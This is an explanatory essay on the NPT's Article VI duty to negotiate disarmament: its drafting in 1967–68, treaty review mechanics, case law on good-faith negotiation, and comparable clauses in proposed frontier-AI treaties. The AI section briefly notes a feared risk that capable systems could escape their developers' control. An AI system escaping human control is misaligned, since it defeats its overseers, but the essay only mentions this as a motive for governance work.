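# Good-faith negotiation duties for leading AI states, modelled on Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

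## What did the nuclear powers promise in Article VI, and why only to negotiate?

A duty to negotiate in good faith legally obliges states to enter talks and pursue them seriously, but not to reach agreement. The best-known example is Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Its parties promised to negotiate on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. Some draft treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) now include a similar duty, under which the leading AI states would promise to negotiate further restraints on AI. These are the states where developers build the most capable systems, at present chiefly the United States and China. How much such a promise would be worth depends partly on what Article VI required and why it required only negotiation.

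### The exchange

The NPT divides its parties into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and remains one under the treaty even if it later builds nuclear weapons. By 2017, 191 states had joined, according to *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Article VI*.

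The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets different duties for the two classes of state. The nuclear-weapon states undertake not to hand their weapons to anyone or help others build them. The other states undertake not to receive, make or seek them. They must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency check all their peaceful nuclear activities, which the treaty does not require of the nuclear-weapon states.

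Non-nuclear-weapon states get several things from the treaty besides neighbours without nuclear weapons. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and obliges parties to facilitate the exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article V promises them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excludes research costs. Some governments in the 1960s expected to use such explosions for vast engineering works. Article VI promises negotiations on disarmament.

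### What the sentence covers

Article VI is a single sentence in which each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" toward two goals, and on a further treaty. The first goal is the "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date", which would mean that the arsenals stop growing and improving. The second is nuclear disarmament, the reduction and eventual removal of the weapons themselves. The further treaty would cover "general and complete disarmament", a much larger project to reduce armaments of every kind under international control. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on principles for it in 1961. The words "at an early date" apply to the arms race, and the article sets no deadline for nuclear disarmament.

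The duty falls on "each of the Parties", so Mexico and Sweden owe it as much as the United States does. That wording matters to lawyers who read the article narrowly. Christopher Ford's *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) argues that the text and its history support only a duty on all states to pursue negotiations. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) went further, describing an obligation to achieve disarmament as well.

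Article VI names no measure that would count as progress towards nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and the treaty appoints no court or other body to decide whether a party has negotiated in good faith. The drafters wrote a stricter duty to negotiate in Article III, which requires non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. These are the only negotiations in the treaty with fixed time limits. For the treaty's first members, talks had to begin within 180 days of its entry into force, and the agreements had to be in force within eighteen months of the start of talks. Later members must begin talks by the day they join. Article V also provides for negotiations, on access to peaceful nuclear explosions, but required only that they begin "as soon as possible" after the treaty came into force.

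### How the article came to be written

The first idea for a treaty was simpler. In 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution under which nuclear-armed states would undertake not to pass on their weapons and all other states would undertake not to acquire them. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) recounts that serious negotiation had to wait until the superpowers had disposed of a plan for a nuclear force shared among NATO members, which took until late 1966.

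By then the states without nuclear weapons had put a condition on record in Resolution 2028, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 19 November 1965. The resolution set out five principles for the future treaty. The treaty should have no loopholes, contain workable provisions, leave room for regional nuclear-free zones, and be a step towards general and complete disarmament, particularly nuclear disarmament. It should also embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The resolution did not define this balance, and much of the argument over the next two years was about that phrase.

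The argument took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, where the United States and the Soviet Union were co-chairs and France left its seat empty. On 24 August 1967 the two superpowers submitted separate but identical drafts. *Disarmament and Related Matters*, a chapter of the United Nations yearbook for 1967, lists a preamble and eight articles, one of which, on inspection, was blank because the two governments could not agree on it. Disarmament appeared only in the preamble, where the parties declared their intention to end the arms race at the earliest possible date. A preamble helps lawyers interpret a treaty, but it does not usually impose duties of its own. The UN General Assembly's *Subject index to annex III of the report of the Conference* (1968) has a table matching the articles of the 1968 drafts with those of August 1967, and it shows no counterpart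 for Article VI.

Mexico was the first to try to fill the gap, in a speech by its ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, on 19 September 1967 (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting*, 1967). He conceded that demanding that the nuclear powers carry out specific disarmament measures in the immediate future "would be tantamount to opposing the very existence of a ...". But he thought they could promise to try to reach agreements with one another, though not to conclude them, since no state controls what another will sign. The promise to try could go into the body of the treaty as a legal duty.

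Castañeda called the duty to negotiate "an imperfect obligation since it would not be accompanied by sanctions", but considered it more than a statement of intention. His draft article was still much firmer than the Article VI that was adopted. It listed the subjects of the talks: a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons, the liquidation of stockpiles, and the elimination of the weapons and their delivery vehicles from national arsenals.

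The American delegate, Adrian Fisher, spoke next that morning, just after delegates had heard a proposal for negotiating "with all speed and perseverance". He explained his government's decision, announced the day before, to deploy a limited system of anti-ballistic missiles. Fisher presented it as a precaution against China and said it would not obstruct arms control.

India rejected the middle course. Nine days later, its ambassador, V. C. Trivedi, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that there can be no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other" (*Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*, 1967). He argued partly from history: British and French delegates had warned in earlier talks that new countries would build the bomb unless the existing nuclear powers stopped production, and new countries then did. Trivedi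 therefore wanted the treaty's basic articles to include a freeze on manufacture, binding on nuclear and non-nuclear states alike. Romania asked for a separate article committing the nuclear powers to specific measures: halting production, cutting stocks and finally destroying the weapons. Brazil asked for a firm undertaking to halt the arms race.

The superpowers returned on 18 January 1968 with revised drafts that contained an Article VI. The British minister Fred Mulley told the House of Commons, in UK Parliament's *Non-Proliferation Agreement*, that the revision took account of views that members had expressed in Geneva. It did so only in part, keeping Mexico's good-faith formula but dropping most of what Mexico had attached to it. Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, listed the losses on 8 February, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the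 Three Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting* (1968): the mention of speed and perseverance, the clear undertaking to arrive at further agreements, and the reference to a test ban.

Myrdal then asked for only small changes. She proposed adding the words "at an early date" and putting "nuclear" before "disarmament", and both changes are in the final text. She also wanted the treaty to mention a comprehensive test ban somewhere, and the preamble now recalls an earlier pledge to seek one. After a joint draft on 11 March and further changes that spring, the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The United Nations resolution commending it repeated that measures on the arms race and on nuclear disarmament had to follow as soon as possible.

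| | Mexico's proposal, September 1967 | Article VI, July 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must negotiate | Each nuclear-weapon state | Every party |
| Pace | "With all speed and perseverance" | "At an early date", for the arms race |
| Purpose of the talks | To arrive at further agreements | "Effective measures", and a treaty on general and complete disarmament |
| Nuclear measures named | Test ban, end of manufacture, liquidation of stockpiles, elimination of weapons and delivery vehicles | None |
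| Sanction for failure | None | None |

### Why the superpowers would not name measures

India and Sweden had earlier favoured a package in which states would renounce nuclear weapons as part of a wider agreement on a test ban, a halt to producing fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that bombs need) and arms cuts by the two superpowers. According to Harries, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union made clear that insisting on these measures would make the treaty impossible to negotiate.

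The test ban, the most advanced item on the list, shows what they had in mind. The Soviet Union would accept a ban on underground tests only if each side monitored the other from outside with its own instruments, while the United States wanted some on-site inspections. Sweden argued in a technical paper that seismology had made inspections unnecessary, since the latest methods would mistake an earthquake for a test only once in fifteen or more years. The United States questioned the paper's conclusions, and according to the United Nations yearbook, the basic positions did not change in 1967. If the NPT had required a test ban, the treaty would have had to wait until the two sides settled this dispute and any that followed.

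Castañeda and Myrdal also gave the legal reason that a state cannot sensibly promise to reach an agreement that needs someone else's consent. This is sound, but it only partly explains why the nuclear powers promised no more than negotiation. A state can stop making bombs without anyone else's consent, which is what Trivedi was asking for. The nuclear powers also made commitments on their own when they wanted to. In December 1967 the United States and the United Kingdom each volunteered to put peaceful nuclear activities of its own under international inspection, which Myrdal welcomed in the same speech. The superpowers refused a freeze on weapons because they did not want one while each was still building against the other. Myrdal's better argument for leaving measures out of the text was that any list might prove counterproductive, because agreement on something not on it might come within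 reach sooner.

All this reflected the nuclear powers' stronger bargaining position. Most governments wanted the NPT for its own sake, because they feared a nuclear-armed neighbour more than they resented the five nuclear powers. Harries mainly attributes the vague language to this calculation, since the nuclear powers knew that the unarmed states would not block the treaty to force disarmament. India, already moving towards a weapon of its own, never signed.

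It is unclear whether the non-nuclear states renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for Article VI. In *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the law professor Daniel Joyner describes the NPT as a quid pro quo contract, with disarmament as one of three equal purposes. A critical review of his book by the Arms Control Association agrees that the nuclear powers' first drafts dealt only with non-proliferation and that the articles on peaceful use and disarmament came in with the non-nuclear states, but it accuses him of choosing his facts. The Geneva speeches do not settle the matter. Castañeda expressly tied his article to the balance of obligations. Myrdal denied that anyone was seeking a quid pro quo and spoke instead of confidence and perspective, but she also asked how states without nuclear weapons could renounce them indefinitely while the others went on escalating. Mulley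 told the committee that the treaty would not last without some progress in disarmament. It seems that nearly everyone expected disarmament to follow and that nobody made the renunciation legally conditional on it. How far disarmament did follow is still bitterly disputed.

### The reviews and the 25-year term

Article VI had no enforcement mechanism, so the non-nuclear states looked for leverage elsewhere in the treaty and found it in two clauses about timing.

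Article VIII provides for a conference of the parties, five years after the treaty's entry into force, to review how the treaty is working. The superpowers' draft had provided for only one such conference. Sweden proposed that a majority of parties should be able to call another every five years, and the United Kingdom proposed that the conference should examine the purposes of the preamble as well as the articles. The British change mattered because most of the language on disarmament was in the preamble. British officials presented the reviews to West Germany as a large concession, using talking points, quoted by Harries, about letting the non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear ones.

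Myrdal asked what was supposed to happen if a review found the record unsatisfactory. She suggested that a blatant disregard for disarmament might count among the "extraordinary events" that entitle a party to withdraw under Article X. The superpowers did not accept this. A review conference can debate Article VI, and a dissatisfied state can block the closing document, but the treaty gives the conference no power to order anything.

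The other clause, in Article X, limited the treaty's life by having the parties decide by majority after 25 years whether to continue the NPT indefinitely or for a fixed period. Some of the strongest resistance to a permanent treaty came from America's own allies. The Italian ambassador, Roberto Caracciolo, called a permanent treaty an iron corset and said Italy would prefer one of steel, which bends. The German chancellor spoke of his responsibility to the younger generation. A fixed term let these governments tell their voters that renouncing nuclear weapons was in some sense provisional, and it gave the nuclear powers a date by which they would want progress to show. The deadline provided this leverage only once, because in May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. After that, the five-yearly reviews were the main occasion the treaty offered for pressing the nuclear-weapon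 states on Article VI.

### What an AI treaty would be about

The AI proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers train such a system by running vast amounts of data through a network of numerical settings and adjusting the settings until the outputs improve. Training takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Supporters of the proposed treaties worry that more capable systems could help people do great harm, or could escape their developers' control.

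Many drafters choose to measure computing power. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a system, above which a treaty's rules apply. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds of training. Ten thousand chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that rate for thirty days, perform about 10²⁵ operations, the figure at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Inspectors can in principle check such a threshold before anybody knows what the system can do. But training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable system each year, and a fixed limit gradually permits capabilities it once excluded.

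A collective pause goes further than a threshold with reporting or safety rules attached. In a collective pause, several states or developers agree to halt training or deployment of systems above some level. Acting together matters because a developer that stops alone may hand its lead to a rival, and a government that orders its companies to stop fears losing ground to countries whose governments do not.

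A drafter who wants a pause or a low threshold today faces much the same difficulty as Castañeda in 1967. The leading AI states are competing with each other, have not agreed how to verify a limit, and might never sign a treaty that insisted on one. Myrdal's point about lists also applies, perhaps with more force, because a measure that looks right for this year's systems may be wrong for those built three years from now. Other states may have to accept burdens of their own, such as inspections of their data centres or a promise not to build frontier systems, and they will ask what the leaders are giving up. A leading state can sign a promise to negotiate without stopping any of its current work, which makes the promise obtainable but is also why Trivedi called such language a platitude.

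## Which AI treaty proposals contain such a promise?

Very few AI treaty proposals contain such a promise. The closest copy of Article VI is in a draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published in November 2023 in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The draft mainly bans AI systems whose training takes more than a fixed amount of computing. Its Article IX adds a promise to negotiate an end to the AI arms race, with most of the wording taken from the NPT.

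| | NPT, Article VI (1968) | Draft treaty, Article IX (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises | "Each of the Parties to the Treaty" | "Each State Party" |
| The promise | "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" | "undertakes to pursue in good faith negotiations" |
| Subject of the talks | "effective measures" | "effective measures" |
| First aim | "cessation of the nuclear arms race" | "cessation of an artificial intelligence arms race" |
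| Pace | "at an early date" | Nothing |
| Second aim | Nuclear disarmament | "prevention of any future artificial intelligence arms race" |
| Further treaty | General and complete disarmament "under strict and effective international control" | Nothing |

Article IX sets no pace for the talks and refers to "an" arms race, where the NPT refers to "the" nuclear arms race. In 1968 it was clear that the United States and the Soviet Union were in one. A government can more easily dispute that there is an AI arms race, since most frontier developers are companies with products to sell. "Arms race" is also not among the nine terms the draft defines, although the preamble mentions race dynamics between countries and between corporations, which favours a broad reading. A state that denied there was a race would still owe talks on preventing a future one, but it could easily put them off on the grounds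 that no race had begun.

In their abstract, Miotti and Wasil call the article "a commitment to avoid an AI arms race", which is stronger than the article's text. A party that negotiated seriously, failed to reach agreement and continued competing within the treaty's other limits would arguably have kept its promise.

### A ban at once, inspections later

Article II of the draft requires every party to prohibit both civilian and military systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold". Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers may proceed if they show that they follow safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. Ten thousand modern AI chips pass the lower limit in under five minutes and the upper one in about three days. The article also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that outperforms people in most or all domains,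 regardless of how much computing they need.

The prohibition covers development, possession and use, with no exception for existing systems. Parties would therefore have to withdraw every system above the limit when they join, which amounts to disarmament. Article IX probably omits disarmament because Article II would already have required it before any talks began.

The phrase "good faith" appears in four other articles. In Article IV, the parties agree to share information in good faith about the monitoring of AI development. In Article V, they agree to negotiate in good faith on a protocol for independent evaluators to investigate inside their borders. Under Article VI, they must negotiate in good faith to create an international agency that would verify compliance, study how to control powerful systems and adjust the two limits. In Article VII, they undertake to "collaborate in good-faith"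 on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. This promise is looser than the others because it does not specify talks.

The promises in Articles V and VI matter most, because the ban depends on them. The NPT required inspections, set deadlines for agreeing the details, and left disarmament to later talks. In Miotti and Wasil's draft, by contrast, the ban applies as soon as the treaty is in force, but inspections depend on a later protocol that has no deadline. Until the parties agree on that protocol, each reports the amount and location of its own large concentrations of chips. The draft requires this reporting to allow for "comprehensive verification" but assigns nobody to verify it. A government that suspected a rival of hiding a data centre would have to rely on its own intelligence services.

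If the talks on an agency failed, the limits would be at risk, because somebody has to lower them as training methods improve. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit, but the draft has no voting rule for changing it. That power was meant for the agency, which could also lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

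Article IX is left to deal with whatever the ban does not cover. Parties could still compete to stockpile chips, build military systems below the limits, or find training methods that get more out of the same computing. The drafters seem to have had this last kind of competition in mind, because Article I defines "algorithmic improvement", but no later article uses the term. Negotiations under Article IX could fill that gap.

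The promise therefore supplements a ban, whereas Article VI of the NPT took the place of one. If talks under Article IX collapsed, the parties would still have to keep their systems below 10²⁴ FLOP, while the nuclear powers could keep every weapon they had if talks under Article VI collapsed. But the 2023 promise also does less to attract the leading states. Article VI let the superpowers postpone the measures they refused to take, but a leading AI state would have to accept the most burdensome measure in the Miotti and Wasil draft before any promise to negotiate applied to it.

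The draft's other procedures are close to the NPT's, except that it calls for conferences every year rather than every five. The purpose of the conferences, to check that the parties are carrying out the preamble and the provisions, comes almost word for word from the NPT's review clause. A party may withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. If a dispute arises, the parties must consult and try to settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Like the NPT, the draft gives no court or agency the task of deciding whether a party has negotiated in good faith.

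### The MIRI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. In November 2025 its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement with fifteen articles and a long commentary. Scher and colleagues also published it in a volume of conference proceedings in July 2026, and both versions describe a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 is a shorter account for general readers.

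The agreement contains no duty to negotiate further restraint in its articles or appendices, although its drafters modelled their preamble on the NPT's and named the NPT's Article I as the precedent for their own. They also adopted the NPT's idea of regular review conferences.

The two first articles resemble each other mostly in their placement. Article I of the NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states from passing on nuclear weapons, which they may keep themselves. MIRI's Article I forbids every party from developing or deploying superintelligence, so all parties are in roughly the same position as the NPT's non-nuclear states. Since no group of states may keep what the others renounce, the drafters had less need for a promise like Article VI to offset unequal obligations.

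They also wrote into the text most of what Miotti and Wasil had left for later talks:

- **Training.** The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, wherever it is.
- **Inspections.** Within 120 days, each party must move every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities under continuous monitoring. The coalition can also order up to twenty short-notice inspections a year in any party's territory, with access within 24 hours.
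- **An international body.** A Coalition Technical Body would begin work under the agreement itself, with no further treaty to negotiate.
- **Research.** The parties must restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body can also propose lower limits, and its director-general can impose urgent changes for thirty days before they need approval. The drafters wanted these powers as a substitute for renegotiating because AI progresses so quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Miotti and Wasil chose in November 2023 would by November 2026 allow systems as capable as those that needed 27 times as much computing, or about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, when the limit was chosen.

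Equal prohibitions would still leave some parties ahead. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement lets people keep running them and bans only modifications that take more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. The 2023 draft would have removed all these models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would therefore keep much of their lead, without promising the other parties that they would negotiate it away.

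The two countries would also control the agreement. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus and may admit others. The drafters compare this council with the NPT's Board of Governors, but the NPT has no governing body. The Board of Governors belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency and has 35 members. Other parties to the MIRI agreement may recommend amendments, which the council must consider but need not adopt. An amendment takes effect for all parties, including any that object, once the council's members agree on it.

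The council convenes a conference every three years for the parties to review the agreement. The drafters chose a shorter interval than the NPT's because AI changes quickly. But the agreement has unlimited duration from the start, so the smaller parties lack the leverage that NPT members had in 1995, when that treaty's initial 25-year term ended. Leaving would also be difficult. A state must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, either surrender its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. It would still face possible sabotage or military attack if it then tried to build superintelligence.

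*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives smaller states more say. Each party has one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year and determines overall policy. Changes to the limits on training, however, go through a fifteen-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected for two years. The draft's articles on training, chips, research and disputes contain no duty to negotiate further limits.

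Negotiation does appear in an appendix to the MIRI agreement, as part of a path towards signing it. Scher and colleagues describe six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other of major training runs.
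3. They lead negotiations on a training ban, chip monitoring and research restrictions, and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement comes into effect.
5. Governments use the time gained to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence safely.

The drafters call this a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it. Nothing in it obliges either government to go from one stage to the next, so a government could carry out the first two stages, take credit for transparency, and stop. A clause modelled on Article VI would probably be most useful here, because the declaration in the first stage could commit both governments to the talks in the third.

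### Other proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals that had appeared since 2023. Most would impose rules above a compute threshold and create a body to supervise them. The review describes no other draft with a clause like Article IX.

Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation is one of the more detailed plans. It would regulate AI from 10²³ FLOP, reserve development above that level for a joint international laboratory, and prohibit it altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An international commission would oversee the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues describe nothing in the treaty that amounts to a duty to negotiate further limits.

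The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* proposes similar measures. Its four core components are global compute thresholds, a collaborative safety laboratory, shared access to safe models and a commission to monitor compliance. None of these is a promise to negotiate. The letter also calls for a procedure to lower the thresholds as training methods improve. If the treaty specified how this procedure worked, some later bargaining would be unnecessary. But if the procedure required every party's consent, the parties would have to negotiate each reduction, and a state that benefited from the existing threshold could refuse.

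PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty to establish an international AI safety agency. Its threshold combines 10²⁵ FLOP with other measures, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable settings in a model) and whether developers expect a system to exceed GPT-4. PauseAI gives priority to recruiting the United States and China, then the European Union, but Scholefield and colleagues mention no special duty on the first two to keep negotiating.

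Framework conventions come closer to Article VI. States first agree on general aims and institutions, then add detailed rules in separate agreements called protocols. The UN's climate convention is the best-known example. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes one for AI. It suggests nine possible protocols on sharing AI's benefits, addressing its risks and making legitimate global decisions about it. One proposed rule would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

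Listing possible protocols does not oblige states to negotiate them. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas therefore recommend, according to Scholefield and colleagues, that an AI framework convention name its potential protocols from the start and set timelines for negotiating them. If states accepted those timelines as binding, the promise would be more precise than Article VI, because each negotiation would have a subject and a date. It could still fail to produce a protocol, because a state could join the talks on time and reject every draft.

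Under Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models, security and company governance above a compute threshold, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The leading states would consent in advance to a pause that others might later order, so the critical negotiation takes place before they sign. This is a greater commitment than a duty to negotiate, and they may be slower to sign as a result.

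Robert Trager and colleagues depart further from the treaty model by proposing an international organisation that would certify whether states meet AI standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Access to markets would then provide the pressure that a duty to negotiate is meant to create by law.

States have agreed on one binding treaty about AI, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in September 2024 (JURIST, *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature*, 2024). Draft treaties that would limit the training of frontier systems are still proposals by researchers and campaigners.

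The table below sorts the proposals by what they would require parties to negotiate after joining. Its entries for the CIGI, Bilge, PauseAI, and Villalobos and Maas proposals are based on Scholefield and colleagues' review.

| Proposal | Who is bound | Duty to negotiate | By when | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, Article V | Every party | A protocol for independent investigations | No date | Conference at least yearly |
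| Miotti and Wasil, Article VI | Every party | An agency to verify the treaty and adjust its limits | No date | Conference at least yearly |
| Miotti and Wasil, Article IX | Every party | An end to any AI arms race, and its prevention | No date | Conference at least yearly |
| Villalobos and Maas, framework convention | Every party | Recommended: protocols named in the convention | Timelines in the convention | An international institution for verification and implementation |
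| CIGI, framework convention | Every party | None described; nine possible protocols | None described | None described |
| Bilge, Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | Every party | None described | – | Supervision by a commission |
| *Urging an International AI Treaty* | Every party | None among its core components | – | A procedure for lowering thresholds |
| PauseAI | Every party, starting with the United States and China | None described | – | Supervision by an agency |
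| Scher and colleagues, MIRI agreement | Every party, under a US–Chinese council | None | – | Conference every three years |
| Scholefield and colleagues, conditional treaty | Every party | None in its core terms | – | Audits by safety institutes |

Only the Miotti and Wasil draft contains clauses requiring parties to negotiate in good faith. One of the three clauses, Article IX, has the same purpose as Article VI of the NPT, and the other two concern the treaty's own enforcement.

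### Every party, or only the leading states?

All three clauses bind every party, but their effect on the leading AI states depends on who joins. The 2023 draft comes into force sixty days after a second state ratifies it. If the United States and China ratified first, the duty would bind the governments whose restraint matters most. But the treaty could also take effect between only Norway and Chile, which have no frontier developers and would have to negotiate with each other about a race they are not part of.

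Universal membership would solve that problem, but it would also extend the duty to small states, which can attend the talks and propose texts but have no large training runs to stop. The leading states could then point out that every party shares the duty, and they could blame slow progress on the number of governments involved. They could also insist that talks include every party, even though an agreement between two or three leading states would achieve most of what the other parties want.

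A clause addressed only to leading AI states would make it clearer who had to act. Mexico's proposal of September 1967 addressed only the nuclear-weapon states, but none of the AI proposals in the table has a similarly limited clause.

Such a clause would have to define which states count as leading. The NPT uses a nuclear explosion as its test, but AI has no similarly visible event. A test could cover any state where a developer had trained a system using more than a set amount of computing, which would bring in new states as they caught up. But developers often do not publish these figures, and Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some of the notable models. A state might also avoid the duty for a while by keeping its largest training runs secret.

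Naming the states would be simpler, and the MIRI agreement shows how a treaty can give named states special responsibilities. Its council starts with the United States and China. Each must run its own effort to verify compliance, and council members pay the coalition's regular budget. The agreement could also require both governments to negotiate further limits, and extend that duty to any state that later joined the council. The two governments might resist this duty because it would be hard for them to blame anyone else if the talks never began, which is also why smaller states would want it.

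## What does the law require of a state that must negotiate in good faith?

International courts and arbitrators have defined the duty to negotiate mostly through disputes over railways, rivers and the seabed. Their rulings are fairly consistent about what conduct breaches it.

### Promising to talk and promising to agree

States can promise in a treaty to negotiate a later agreement, which lawyers call a *pactum de negotiando*, or to conclude one, which they call a *pactum de contrahendo*. Article VI of the NPT is a promise to negotiate, while Article III, on inspections, is a promise to conclude agreements.

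Legal duties can be obligations of conduct, which require a state to act in a certain way whatever the outcome, or obligations of result, which require it to bring about a stated outcome. A doctor normally owes a patient careful treatment but does not guarantee a cure, whereas a builder who has promised a house by June must deliver it. A promise to negotiate normally creates an obligation of conduct, so a court looks at how the state behaved during the talks. Article VI is unusual because the International Court of Justice decided in 1996 that it also requires a result.

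The standard authority on the difference is *Railway Traffic between Lithuania and Poland*, a 1931 advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. Before the First World War, trains ran from Vilna (now Vilnius) to the Baltic port of Libau. Fighting destroyed a stretch of the line, and nobody restored it after a Polish general occupied Vilna in October 1920. Lithuania kept its part closed as a peaceful reprisal, and meant to do so until a court or arbitrator decided who should have the city.

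In December 1927 the Council of the League of Nations recommended in a resolution that Poland and Lithuania open direct negotiations as soon as possible. Both governments had taken part in adopting the resolution, and the court held that their acceptance bound them. Talks at Königsberg in 1928 achieved nothing on the railway. Poland argued that the two states had undertaken to reach agreement as well as to negotiate, so Lithuania had to reopen the line. The court held that the governments had to enter into negotiations and "pursue them as far as possible, with a view to concluding agreements", but did not have to reach an agreement, so Lithuania could leave the line closed.

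The court stated this standard without applying it. The League had asked only whether Lithuania had to open the railway, so the judges never examined whether either government had pursued the Königsberg talks as far as possible. Later cases showed how a state could fail to meet the standard.

### What counts as serious negotiation

In the 1960s, West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands had to divide part of the North Sea's continental shelf, the seabed that extends from their coasts. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted lines of equidistance, on which every point is equally far from both countries' coasts. Because the German coast curves inward between its neighbours' coasts, the two lines would have met and left West Germany with a triangle of seabed.

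When the three governments negotiated in 1965 and 1966, Denmark and the Netherlands were convinced that the law already obliged West Germany to accept equidistance, so they saw no reason to offer anything else. In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), the International Court of Justice found that no such rule existed. It held that the parties could not treat negotiation as a formality before one method applied automatically. They had to make the talks "meaningful", which is impossible when a party "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". The earlier talks had failed that test, and the parties were to negotiate again on the basis of the judgment.

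Denmark and the Netherlands seem to have believed sincerely in their legal position. A state can therefore fail the test without being dishonest, if it is so sure of its rights that it sees nothing to discuss. The failure had little consequence for them beyond another round of talks. The court also told the parties what to take into account in that round, including the shape of the coasts, the resources of the seabed and the length of each coastline. It could do this because the law already required an equitable division of the shelf. Judges would have less guidance if a treaty told states to negotiate but gave no principles for the outcome.

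An earlier dispute between France and Spain shows what serious negotiation can look like even when it fails. Lake Lanoux lies in the French Pyrenees, and its water flows into the Carol, a river that irrigates land across the Spanish border. France wanted to dam the lake, raise its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and divert the water to another valley to generate electricity. A tunnel would return the same amount of water to the Carol before the river reached Spain. Under an agreement of 1866, each country had to notify the other of such works and safeguard the interests on both sides. Spain argued that France also needed its consent.

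The Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) rejected that argument, because it would have given one state a veto over what another did on its own territory. More often, the arbitrators observed, states have to look for an agreement through talks but may act without one. They considered this a real duty all the same, and gave examples of how a state could breach it:

- breaking off the discussions without justification;
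- delaying abnormally;
- disregarding the agreed procedures;
- systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests.

France first offered compensation for the lost water, then proposed to return part of it, and in 1954 agreed to return all of it. The next year it added a guaranteed minimum of 20 million cubic metres. In March 1956 it offered to time the flow to suit Spanish farmers and to keep a reserve for exceptionally dry years. The Spanish delegation replied that it could not accept any diversion and that there was therefore no use in discussing volumes.

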